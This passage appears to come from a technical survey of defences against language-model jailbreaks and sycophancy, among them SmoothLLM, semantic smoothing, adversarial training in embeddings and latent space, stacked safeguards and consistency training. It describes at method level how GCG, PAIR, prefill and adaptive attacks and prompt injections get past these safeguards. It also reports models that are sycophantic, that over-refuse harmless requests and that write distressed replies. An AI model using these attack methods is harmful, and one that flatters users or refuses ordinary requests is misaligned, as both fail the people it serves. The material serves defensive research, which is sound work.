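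A rewrite that preserves a prompt's meaning can also preserve an attack that works through that meaning, even when the attack is a GCG addition that looks like random characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used a model to paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, and in 83 of them the addition became a readable instruction. Evaluators then saw two paraphrases and the model's response to one of the original prompts. They picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

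### SmoothLLM and the vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, observed that GCG's additions are fragile, and that changing a tenth of their characters at random usually makes the attack fail. Their defence adapts randomised smoothing to prompts:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each, for example by swapping them for other characters.
2. Run the model on every copy.
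3. Have an automatic judge decide whether each response complies with a harmful request, and take the majority verdict.
4. Return one of the responses that agree with the majority.

The vote amplifies whatever a single copy does. If each of nine copies is independently safe with probability p, the majority is safe with probability

Σ C(9, t) · pᵗ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵗ, summed over t from 5 to 9

where C(9, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of nine. With p = 0.8 the majority is safe 98% of the time, but with p = 0.4 it is safe only 27% of the time.

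To calculate p, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its added string change. Their prompts for Llama-2, an open model from 2023, averaged 168 characters, of which the attack had added 95. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the added string. If k is 8, the attack fails on any one copy about 78% of the time and on a majority of nine copies about 97% of the time. If k is 10, these fall to about 39% and 25%. The result therefore depends heavily on k, which the defender does not control, whereas a guarantee with a certified radius holds for every attack within that radius.

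Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, another open model, and on about half of those to Llama-2. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters swapped, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%, and with more than six copies they fell below 1%. Character swaps disrupt readable prompts less. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes the prompts, kept about half of its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

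Robey and colleagues also ran GCG against the defence itself, and it did no better than before. But they had to use a differentiable stand-in for the defence, so the attack may have failed because the stand-in was poor.

The model must run once for each copy, so ten copies take ten times the computation. Accuracy on ordinary questions also falls. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

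Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a vote over four altered copies of each prompt on two models. On prompts built to attack the undefended model, the vote reduced attack success on Vicuna-7B from 76% to 54%, but on Llama-2-7B the rate was 17% with the vote and 15% without it. On prompts built to attack the vote, Llama-2 complied with 53% when the vote was in place and 42% when it was not. With only 100 prompts, that difference could be due to chance. A vote can still do harm if altered characters weaken a model's refusals, because the model then complies with most copies and the vote selects one of those responses.

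### Semantic smoothing

Ji and colleagues kept the vote but replaced random character changes with seven kinds of rewriting. The protected model corrects the spelling, puts verbs in the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates the prompt into French, summarises it, paraphrases it or reformats it. A small network uses the prompt to give each kind a probability, and the system draws one for each copy. Training rewards this network when the model refuses an attacked prompt or answers an ordinary one correctly. The network learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacked prompts, and spelling corrections and tense changes, which leave the wording almost intact, for ordinary ones.

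The table gives results for Vicuna-13B. "Reused" prompts had succeeded against the undefended model, while "aimed" prompts come from running PAIR on the defended system. The last column gives the share of answers to ordinary prompts that GPT-4 preferred to an older model's.

| Defence | GCG, reused | PAIR, reused | PAIR, aimed | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 86.9% |
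| One paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 70% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM with swapped characters | 0% | 46% | 48% | 58.7% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 38% | 63.1% |
| Vote with learned choice of rewriting | 2% | 20% | 34% | 84.4% |

A single paraphrase stopped almost two thirds of the reused PAIR prompts but gave almost no protection when PAIR could respond to the defence. The learned choice kept more of its benefit in that setting, reducing PAIR's success rate from 76% to 34%, and it hardly affected ordinary answers. Each rate comes from 50 requests, so small differences mean little. The network had trained on GCG and PAIR prompts, but it did nearly as well on reused prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that was not in its training and that succeeded 26% of the time.

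Semantic smoothing needs more computation than SmoothLLM because the model has to write each altered copy. Nine copies require nine rewrites, nine answers and nine judgments of those answers.

### Training on altered representations

Adversarial training changes the model itself, so it adds nothing to the cost of answering a prompt. Searching for a new text attack at every training step is extremely slow, however. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by altering the numbers inside the network. If h(x) is the representation of prompt x at a chosen layer and g is the rest of the network, training solves

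minimise over the weights the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(x) + δ), y ) ]

Latent training uses Mądry and colleagues' objective but applies the change δ to an inner layer instead of the input. Representations are continuous, so a few gradient steps can find a harmful δ. Casper and colleagues (2024) used the method without aiming at any particular harmful output. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that it sometimes made a model more likely to forget triggers planted in its training data.

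Xhonneux and colleagues instead altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input. Their attack adds a change of l2 length at most ε to each token's embedding, chosen to make a specific harmful reply more likely. Their method CAT then minimises

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The last term preserves the model's performance on ordinary requests. The middle term, which penalises the harmful reply, can fall without limit. Reducing that reply's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the loss by 6.9, as much as raising the refusal's probability from 0.001 to 1. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore largely stop rewarding reductions in this term beyond a cut-off.

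A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary prompts. It compares how strongly the trained model prefers the refusal to the harmful reply under attack with how strongly the original model prefers it on the unaltered prompt. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's preference to the original's. With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when this ratio is e², or about 7.4. A higher ratio raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

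Each embedding attack took ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, whereas R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains on GCG attacks, needed 2,570 passes. The table shows attack success rates on two small open models, measured on 40 harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
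|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 20% | 7.5% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Robustness to altered embeddings carried over to text attacks, though unevenly. CAT did little or nothing against PAIR on these two models, and CAPO made Mistral refuse about a third of harmless requests. Fine-tuning another model, Gemma, with CAPO but without altering the embeddings gave no robustness, so the gain came from the alterations.

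Standard tests can miss over-refusal. The model trained with R2D2 scored well on multiple-choice benchmarks but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, and refused even "Tell me a story". It refused mainly when prompts included chat formatting, which the benchmarks omit.

### Why altered embeddings might protect against text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from N examples in its prompt. An attacker changes the last M examples by at most ρ each. After training with embedding changes of size ε, the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

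(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a fixed embedding matrix, a larger ε lowers the bound, so training in the embedding space can limit the damage from changes to the input itself.

The size of this effect depends on σ_min. If every singular value is 1, an ε of 1 halves the expression, but the ε of 0.05 in Fu and Wang's experiments lowers it by less than 0.001%. The bound therefore explains little of the gain in real models unless their smallest singular values are about as small as ε. It also covers only a linear model on regression problems, which don't involve refusals.

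The formula suggests avoiding both very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang modified CAT by adding a penalty on the spread of these values. On Vicuna-7B, CAT alone reduced GCG's success rate from 84.6% to 12.6%, but it also reduced how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to an older model's, from 77% to 37%. With the penalty, GCG succeeded 16.4% of the time and the judge preferred the model's answers 65% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the judge preferred the model's answers 46% of the time with CAT alone and only 30% with the penalty.

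These comparisons do not isolate the penalty's effect, because the new method also gave the safety part of the loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, which alone could preserve more ordinary ability. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold produced no clear trend in robustness or answer quality.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also act on representations but do not smooth them. They train the model so that its representations of harmful content point in a different direction from the original model's, which disrupts a harmful reply as the model produces it. A second loss term keeps representations of harmless content close to the original model's. Training needs examples of harmful content but no search for attacks. Activation consistency training also sets a target for the model's representations, but it uses the same model's representations of a clean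 prompt.

### Seven layered safeguards

Developers often stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In 2025, adaptive evaluation overcame most of the published defences it tested, so Alotaibi and Ahmed designed their attacks with knowledge of each safeguard. They placed seven around Vicuna-7B:

- a perplexity filter;
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens;
- a guard model, which is a separate network trained to recognise harmful prompts and replies;
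- two probes, simple classifiers that read Vicuna's representations at an early and a middle layer;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- the vote over four altered copies.

If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each let through 30% together let through 9% if their failures are unrelated, 21.6% if ρ is 0.6 and 30% if ρ is 1.

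The correlation between safeguards depends on how the experimenter measures it. Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests succeeded. For pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Correlations this high can arise without a shared weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, and accounting for differences in difficulty between requests removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

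Every safeguard then received the same 800 attack prompts. The perplexity filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so both systems returned Vicuna's own answer every time. Their failures therefore correlated perfectly with each other and with those of the undefended model, and an attack built for one worked on the other. High transfer between safeguards can thus mean that they leave the underlying model unprotected, even if their detection methods share no flaw. Four of the seven safeguards made almost no difference on these prompts, which was clear only because the test included the undefended model.

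Counting blocked prompts can overstate a defence's benefit. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. Its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

Finally, they attacked the assembled stack. The table compares the results on Vicuna with refusals of 100 harmless prompts.

| Safeguards | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
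|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model gave almost no extra protection but more than tripled the refusals. The full stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, taken from a benchmark for over-refusal.

The combined safeguards performed worse than separate tests had predicted. When the six weaker safeguards were tested separately, 47% of the requests got past all of them, but the measured success rate was 57%. Similarly, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone, while the stack refused 83%. The safeguards interact because the system prompt and the altered copies change what the model and the later safeguards receive.

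The guard model's own effectiveness depended on the attack. A different kind of attack, which tried only a thirtieth as many prompts, got past it in 19% of attempts, compared with 22% when Vicuna had no safeguard.

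## 2024 to 2026: consistency training for language models

A language model that answers a plain question correctly may change its answer when the user adds an irrelevant remark. Consistency training uses the model's answer to the plain question as the training target for the altered question. Unsupervised data augmentation similarly trains an image classifier to keep its original prediction when the image changes. Because the model generates the target answers, nobody has to write them by hand.

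A clean prompt might be the question "What is 7 × 8?" with two answer choices, (A) 54 and (B) 56. The wrapped version adds a remark by the user, such as "I think it's A". The model may then pick A to agree with the user, a fault called sycophancy. Many jailbreaks similarly disguise a request that the model would refuse if it were stated plainly. In both cases the model already behaves well on the clean prompt, so training only has to extend that behaviour to the wrapped one.

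### Copying the clean answer

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024 to reduce sycophancy and related biases. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, extended it to jailbreaks. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its response.
2. Attach that response to the wrapped prompt.
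3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the wrapped prompt.

The loss in step 3 is the ordinary cross-entropy for language models:

−Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens t of the saved response y

Suppose the saved response is "B", and the user's remark has lowered the model's probability for "B" to 40%. The loss is then −log 0.4 = 0.92. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. Real responses often include an explanation or a long chain of reasoning, and BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole response.

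### Matching the clean activations

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's activations on the two prompts instead of its answers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. These numbers can depend on earlier tokens, so if the prompt begins "I think it's A" and then asks for 7 × 8, the remark changes the numbers for every later token, including those in the question.

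Irpan and colleagues first tested whether removing these changes would stop sycophancy. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean prompt. Then they ran the model on the wrapped prompt and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every layer and prompt position, a technique called activation patching. The share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer raised it to only 65%.

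The 86% is probably about as high as this measure can go. The test questions come from MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, and the model answers 61% of them correctly when the user makes no remark. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the user's wrong answer 13% of the time by chance.

Patching requires the clean prompt, which a deployed model does not have. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. It minimises the average, over layers l and shared tokens t, of

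‖ h_θ(wrapped)[l, t] − h_θ₀(clean)[l, t] ‖²

where h is the residual stream, θ stands for the weights in training and θ₀ for the original weights. If a token's clean activations are (2, 1) and its wrapped activations are (2.6, 0.2), the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

The clean activations come from the original model and serve as a fixed target. If they could change during training, the loss could also fall because the clean activations became more like the wrapped ones, and the model might then choose A with or without the remark.

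ACT compares activations only over the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. This run contains the whole question if the user's remark comes first, but may contain only the marker that ends the prompt if the remark comes last. Irpan and colleagues also tried matching every position, but the model's behaviour diverged during training. Using only the shared ending makes training more stable but weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end.

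ACT needs only pairs of prompts, not responses. Unlike latent adversarial training, it does not search for harmful changes to the activations. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT's sycophancy avoidance was 64.0%, well below the 86% from patching. ACT matched fewer positions than patching, and training brings activations closer without making them identical.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks in 2025

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two other kinds of fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the wrapped one. The "stale data" method is ordinary fine-tuning on responses from an older model. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

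| Model | Untrained | Stale data | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

BCT and ACT did about equally well. Neither lowered accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions by more than 2.5 percentage points, and both raised it slightly on three of the five models. DPO was the best method on the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only frontier model in the study, considerably more sycophantic.

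For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model refused when they were plain but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The filter matters because the model's response to the plain request is the training target for the wrapped one. If the model already complies with the plain request, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains it to comply more reliably. Consistency training can also amplify sycophancy in models that give faulty answers to clean prompts.

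The next table gives the results on Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm is a set of unambiguously harmful requests, here with jailbreaks added. The third column averages the attack success rates on ClearHarm and a second set of jailbreaks, and the last column averages the results on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm attack success | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered |
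|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Stale data | 11.2% | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 38.1% | 88.3% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT but also refused more harmless requests. The last column overstates how often ordinary users would see a refusal, because the test prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. The test used only 191 prompts, so the margin of error for BCT is about nine points either way. Irpan and colleagues chose the training settings that best balanced safety and helpfulness on other data, and some milder BCT settings refused fewer harmless requests. They did not mix harmless prompts into the training data, the usual remedy for over-refusal.

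Training with both the BCT and ACT losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone. Attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time on average, and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT gradient dominated, because ACT worked best with a very small loss weight. The two methods also change the model differently. In sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

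The test jailbreaks included some types that were absent from training, but no attacker adapted to the trained models.

### Fresh and stale answers

Developers often reuse fine-tuning data from one model to the next, and Irpan and colleagues describe two risks of doing so. Specification staleness means the stored answers follow an outdated policy, for example by refusing requests that the developer now allows. Capability staleness means the answers come from a weaker model and train the new one to perform worse. BCT avoids both by generating its targets with the current model before training.

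The sycophancy results support the concern about capability. The stale answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and training on them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. But training on the same answers did not lower Gemma 2 27B's accuracy, which was 76.9% before and 77.3% after.

For jailbreaks, the stale answers came from only one model generation earlier. The results were mixed. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on stale answers stopped fewer attacks than BCT, but the model answered more of the harmless requests. On Gemma 3 4B, it cut ClearHarm attack success to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT, but the model answered fewer of the harmless requests. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with stale answers than with BCT on all three models tested.

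Stale data thus seems to matter most when the older model is much weaker. GPT-3.5-Turbo also came from a different developer, so differences in style may have added to the harm. No experiment is needed to show the specification benefit, since fresh answers follow the current model's policy. But the benefit depends on that model already following the intended policy.

### Training on the model's current answers

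BCT trains a model only on responses that the original model wrote to clean prompts. Given a wrapped prompt, the model may start its response differently, for example by reasoning that the user seems sure of A. BCT does not train it to recover from such a start.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, addressed this with on-policy consistency training (OPCT). "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in its current state. OPCT starts with two copies of a model, a student that it trains and a teacher that it keeps frozen:

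1. The student answers the wrapped prompt.
2. The teacher receives the clean prompt together with the student's answer, and computes a probability for each token of that answer.
3. Training makes tokens less likely where the student gave them a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely where it gave them a lower one.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

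The score for token yₜ is

δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose that after the user's remark, the student picks A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. The teacher, which has not seen the remark, gives A 2% and B 98%. If the student writes A, the score is log(0.6/0.02) = 3.40, a large penalty. If it writes B, the score is log(0.4/0.98) = −0.90, which rewards the choice. The average over the student's answers is 0.6 × 3.40 − 0.4 × 0.90 = 1.68.

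This average is KL(student ‖ teacher), called the reverse KL divergence because the student comes first. BCT's loss equals KL(teacher ‖ student) plus a constant when its saved responses are random samples from the original model. Both divergences are zero when the student assigns each answer to a wrapped prompt the same probability that the teacher assigns it for the clean prompt. During training, however, BCT weights mistakes by how often the teacher would write a text, while OPCT weights them by how often the student writes it.

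Han and colleagues tested sycophancy on 6,000 pairs of prompts. They measured how much more often a model picks the suggested wrong answer when the user's remark is included, which removes errors the model would have made anyway. This difference fell from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, from 13.3 to 3.5 on Nemotron-30B and from 5.6 to 1.2 on gpt-oss-20b. With BCT, it fell to 6.6, 6.6 and 3.3 respectively.

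In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked which factor raises the risk of lung cancer. The model trained with BCT identified the correct option in its reasoning but chose another because the prompt attributed it to a leading expert. The model trained with OPCT recalled a study that supported the correct option and chose that option.

### OPCT under adaptive attack

BCT and OPCT reduced attack success on a fixed set of held-out jailbreaks from 32–38% without training to between 0% and 4.1%. Han and colleagues then tested each defended model with an attacker trained specifically against it. The table shows the share of 83 harmful requests for which at least one of the attacker's attempts succeeded, and scores on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and following exact instructions (IFEval).

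| Model and training | Adaptive attack success | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
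| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper's abstract and main text give conflicting averages for BCT under this attack, so the results for each model are a better guide. OPCT did better than BCT on both Qwen models. Both methods scored zero on gpt-oss-20b, but BCT's score is weak evidence of robustness because the trained model had lost most of its abilities. A model that can no longer solve mathematics problems may also be unable to write a harmful answer that the automatic judge would rate as convincing.

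The "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title does not hold for every model. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT lowered the MATH-500 score by 21.6 points, nearly as much as BCT did, and the GPQA-Diamond score by 19.2 points. All three models also became worse at following exact instructions. OPCT is slower than BCT because the student model generates new answers throughout training. Training against sycophancy on three models took about 48 hours with OPCT and about 2.5 hours with BCT, including BCT's data generation.

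OPCT can also train a model to use information that its prompt lacks. In another experiment, the teacher received a relevant safety fact, for example that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the student received only a parent's request for a recipe. The student had to learn to mention the hazard without being given the fact. On topics absent from training, OPCT beat fine-tuning on the teacher's saved answers for two of three models and matched it on the third. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, became more likely to refuse harmless requests on the same topics.

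Han and colleagues compared OPCT only with this kind of fine-tuning and did not test ACT, DPO or other reinforcement learning. Their results show that training on the model's current answers helps, but not that OPCT is the best consistency method.

### ACT on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before it answers. BCT has to supervise all of that text, while ACT supervises only the prompt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares the two methods on five reasoning models, using the same prompt pairs for both.

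They tested jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model is meant to process, such as a line in a document that tells the model to abandon the user's task. The clean prompt is the same task without the hidden instruction. An injection counted as successful if the model's response began with a set word. The table shows attack success for attackers trained against each defended model, where lower is better.

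| Model | Jailbreaks: none | BCT | ACT | Injections: none | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15.3% | 0% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88% | 57% | 33% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

ACT defended against jailbreaks better than BCT on four models and tied with it on GPT-OSS-20B. ACT was also clearly better against injections on three models. BCT was slightly better against them on Phi-4-reasoning, but it cut that model's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%. Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B-it from injections. Even on the three models where ACT was clearly better, injections still succeeded on 37% to 63% of test examples, so ACT is a much weaker defence against injections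 than against jailbreaks.

Fixed attacks gave a misleading picture of how well BCT and ACT defend GPT-OSS-20B against prompt injections. Attacks succeeded less often against BCT than against ACT on all three fixed benchmarks (4.4% against 29.6% on one of them), but more often against BCT once the attacker trained against the defended model. Under this adaptive attack, however, ACT did not increase the share of examples on which the model completed the user's task at least once without obeying the injection. That share was 39.8% both with ACT and with no defence, and 68.5% with BCT.

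Jailbreak training also reduced general ability more with ACT than with BCT on every model. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points with ACT, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 with BCT. This comparison is incomplete because MMLU does not measure over-refusal, which was BCT's main drawback in the tests by Irpan and colleagues.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, jailbreak training with BCT lowered GPT-OSS-20B's MMLU accuracy only from 83.1% to 80.7%, whereas BCT had badly degraded the model in the OPCT experiments. The training set-up probably explains the difference. Shah and colleagues added a loss on 100 ordinary prompts to preserve normal behaviour. Han and colleagues trained the model with BCT on 100 harmful requests for nine passes through the data, at ten times the learning rate they used for OPCT. The collapse in their table may therefore reflect those settings more than a general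 weakness of BCT.

### Why ACT's ranking changed

In 2025, BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but in 2026 ACT usually did better. Adaptive attacks alone cannot explain the change, because ACT also did much better than BCT against fixed jailbreaks on some of the newer models. On Qwen3-1.7B, fixed jailbreaks succeeded 2.4% of the time with ACT and 51.0% with BCT.

Reasoning is one likely cause. Irpan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. When a model reasons before answering, BCT trains it to refuse after a particular kind of safe reasoning, whereas ACT changes the model's state just before the reasoning begins. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing the defended models' reasoning with text that favoured compliance. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the requests, while most BCT models lost much of their robustness. ACT thus appears to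 determine the refusal before the model starts to reason.

The shared tokens also differed. In 2025, a wrapped prompt often contained the clean request word for word, so the shared run could include part of the request. In 2026, the jailbreaks were complete rewrites, and the clean and jailbreak prompts typically shared only about six tokens, the markers that end the user's message and open the model's reply. ACT therefore applied only where the model is about to respond. This may be a better place to change the decision to refuse than the many positions of a long request.

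Shah and colleagues also used different models, fewer training pairs and the added loss on ordinary prompts. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most, but the evidence does show that neither method is better in general.

### Attention and MLP targets

A consistency loss can also apply to other parts of a transformer. Each layer has two main components, attention and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention consists of several heads, each of which sets how much a token draws on every earlier token. The MLP then processes each token's numbers separately. Both components add their results to the residual stream.

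Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced one method for attention and another for the MLP. Attention consistency training penalises differences between how each head distributes its attention on the clean and wrapped prompts, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence that AugMix used for class predictions. MLP consistency training penalises the cosine distance between the MLP's inner activations, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. This distance ignores magnitude, so activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of 0, although the squared distance that ACT uses would be 25. Training changes only the attention weights, so the model has to learn to route information so that the unchanged MLP receives similar inputs for both prompts.

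In one sycophancy test, averaged over five models, attention consistency training reduced the effect of the user's remark to 2% of its original size, and MLP consistency training reduced it to 19%. Both did better than BCT. In a second sycophancy test, ACT did best, leaving 3% of the effect. On jailbreaks, attention consistency training had the largest average gain, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error.

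Training with any one of the three internal methods also lowered the losses of the other two. All three shifted the model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different direction. In one sycophancy test, Gautam and colleagues copied a single middle-layer activation from a model trained on an internal target into the untrained model. This recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the trained model was right and the untrained one had followed the user's wrong answer. Whether the training target is attention, the MLP or the residual stream may therefore matter less than whether it is internal activations or written answers.

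### Failures that start in the response

That second choice matters a great deal for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The prompt before those words is the same with and without the attack, and later tokens cannot affect its activations. Gautam, Shah and colleagues point out that a method that compares these activations therefore has nothing to correct. BCT trains on the response and reduced the success rate of prefill attacks to zero.

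BCT was also the only method that reduced Gemma models' tendency to write increasingly distressed responses when a user keeps rejecting their answers. The three internal methods made this slightly worse. In another test, biographical facts in the prompt led a model to speak as a harmful historical figure. BCT and MLP consistency training both stopped this, but the MLP method also worsened the model's responses about harmless figures. BCT also helped models that misbehaved mainly when a particular system prompt was present.

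Gautam and colleagues suggest using internal targets when every wrapped token position has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the fault develops over the course of the response. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the first condition is too strict, because ACT stopped most of their attacks even though the clean and wrapped jailbreaks shared only about six tokens.

### Transfer between threats

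Training against one threat can change a model's behaviour under another. Gautam and colleagues trained versions of Gemma-3-27B with a strong method for each of three threats, then tested them on four threats. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model, distress is an average score from 0 to 10, and the prefill column shows how much the attack increases compliance. Lower is better throughout.

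| Trained against | Sycophancy | ClearHarm attack success | Distress | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52% |
| Sycophancy (MLP target) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34% |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34% |
| Distress (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40% |

Jailbreak training cut sycophancy by more than half, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that both threats work by getting the model to follow misleading context, so learning to resist one helps with the other. But the same training did not reduce jailbreaks on ClearHarm, where attack success was 49% before training and 51% after. All three kinds of training also made prefill attacks less effective, and the comparison did not include a model trained on ordinary prompts, so part of the apparent transfer may come from fine-tuning in general.

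Training against distress raised the ClearHarm attack success rate from 49% to 87%, probably because it taught the model to stay calm and keep helping under pressure. That behaviour is appropriate when a user rejects a correct solution, but not when a user keeps pressing for something harmful. Training against sycophancy also made distress worse. Developers who use consistency training against one fault therefore need to test for others, including faults that the training data doesn't cover.

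These results come from one model, and Gautam and colleagues chose methods that had already done well against the threats they target. The jailbreak result also differs sharply from that of Irpan and colleagues, who used BCT to reduce ClearHarm attack success on the same model from 76.4% to 11.0%. The two studies used different wrappers and training data, so BCT's effect on jailbreaks seems to depend heavily on those details.

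### Anchoring on answers that can be checked

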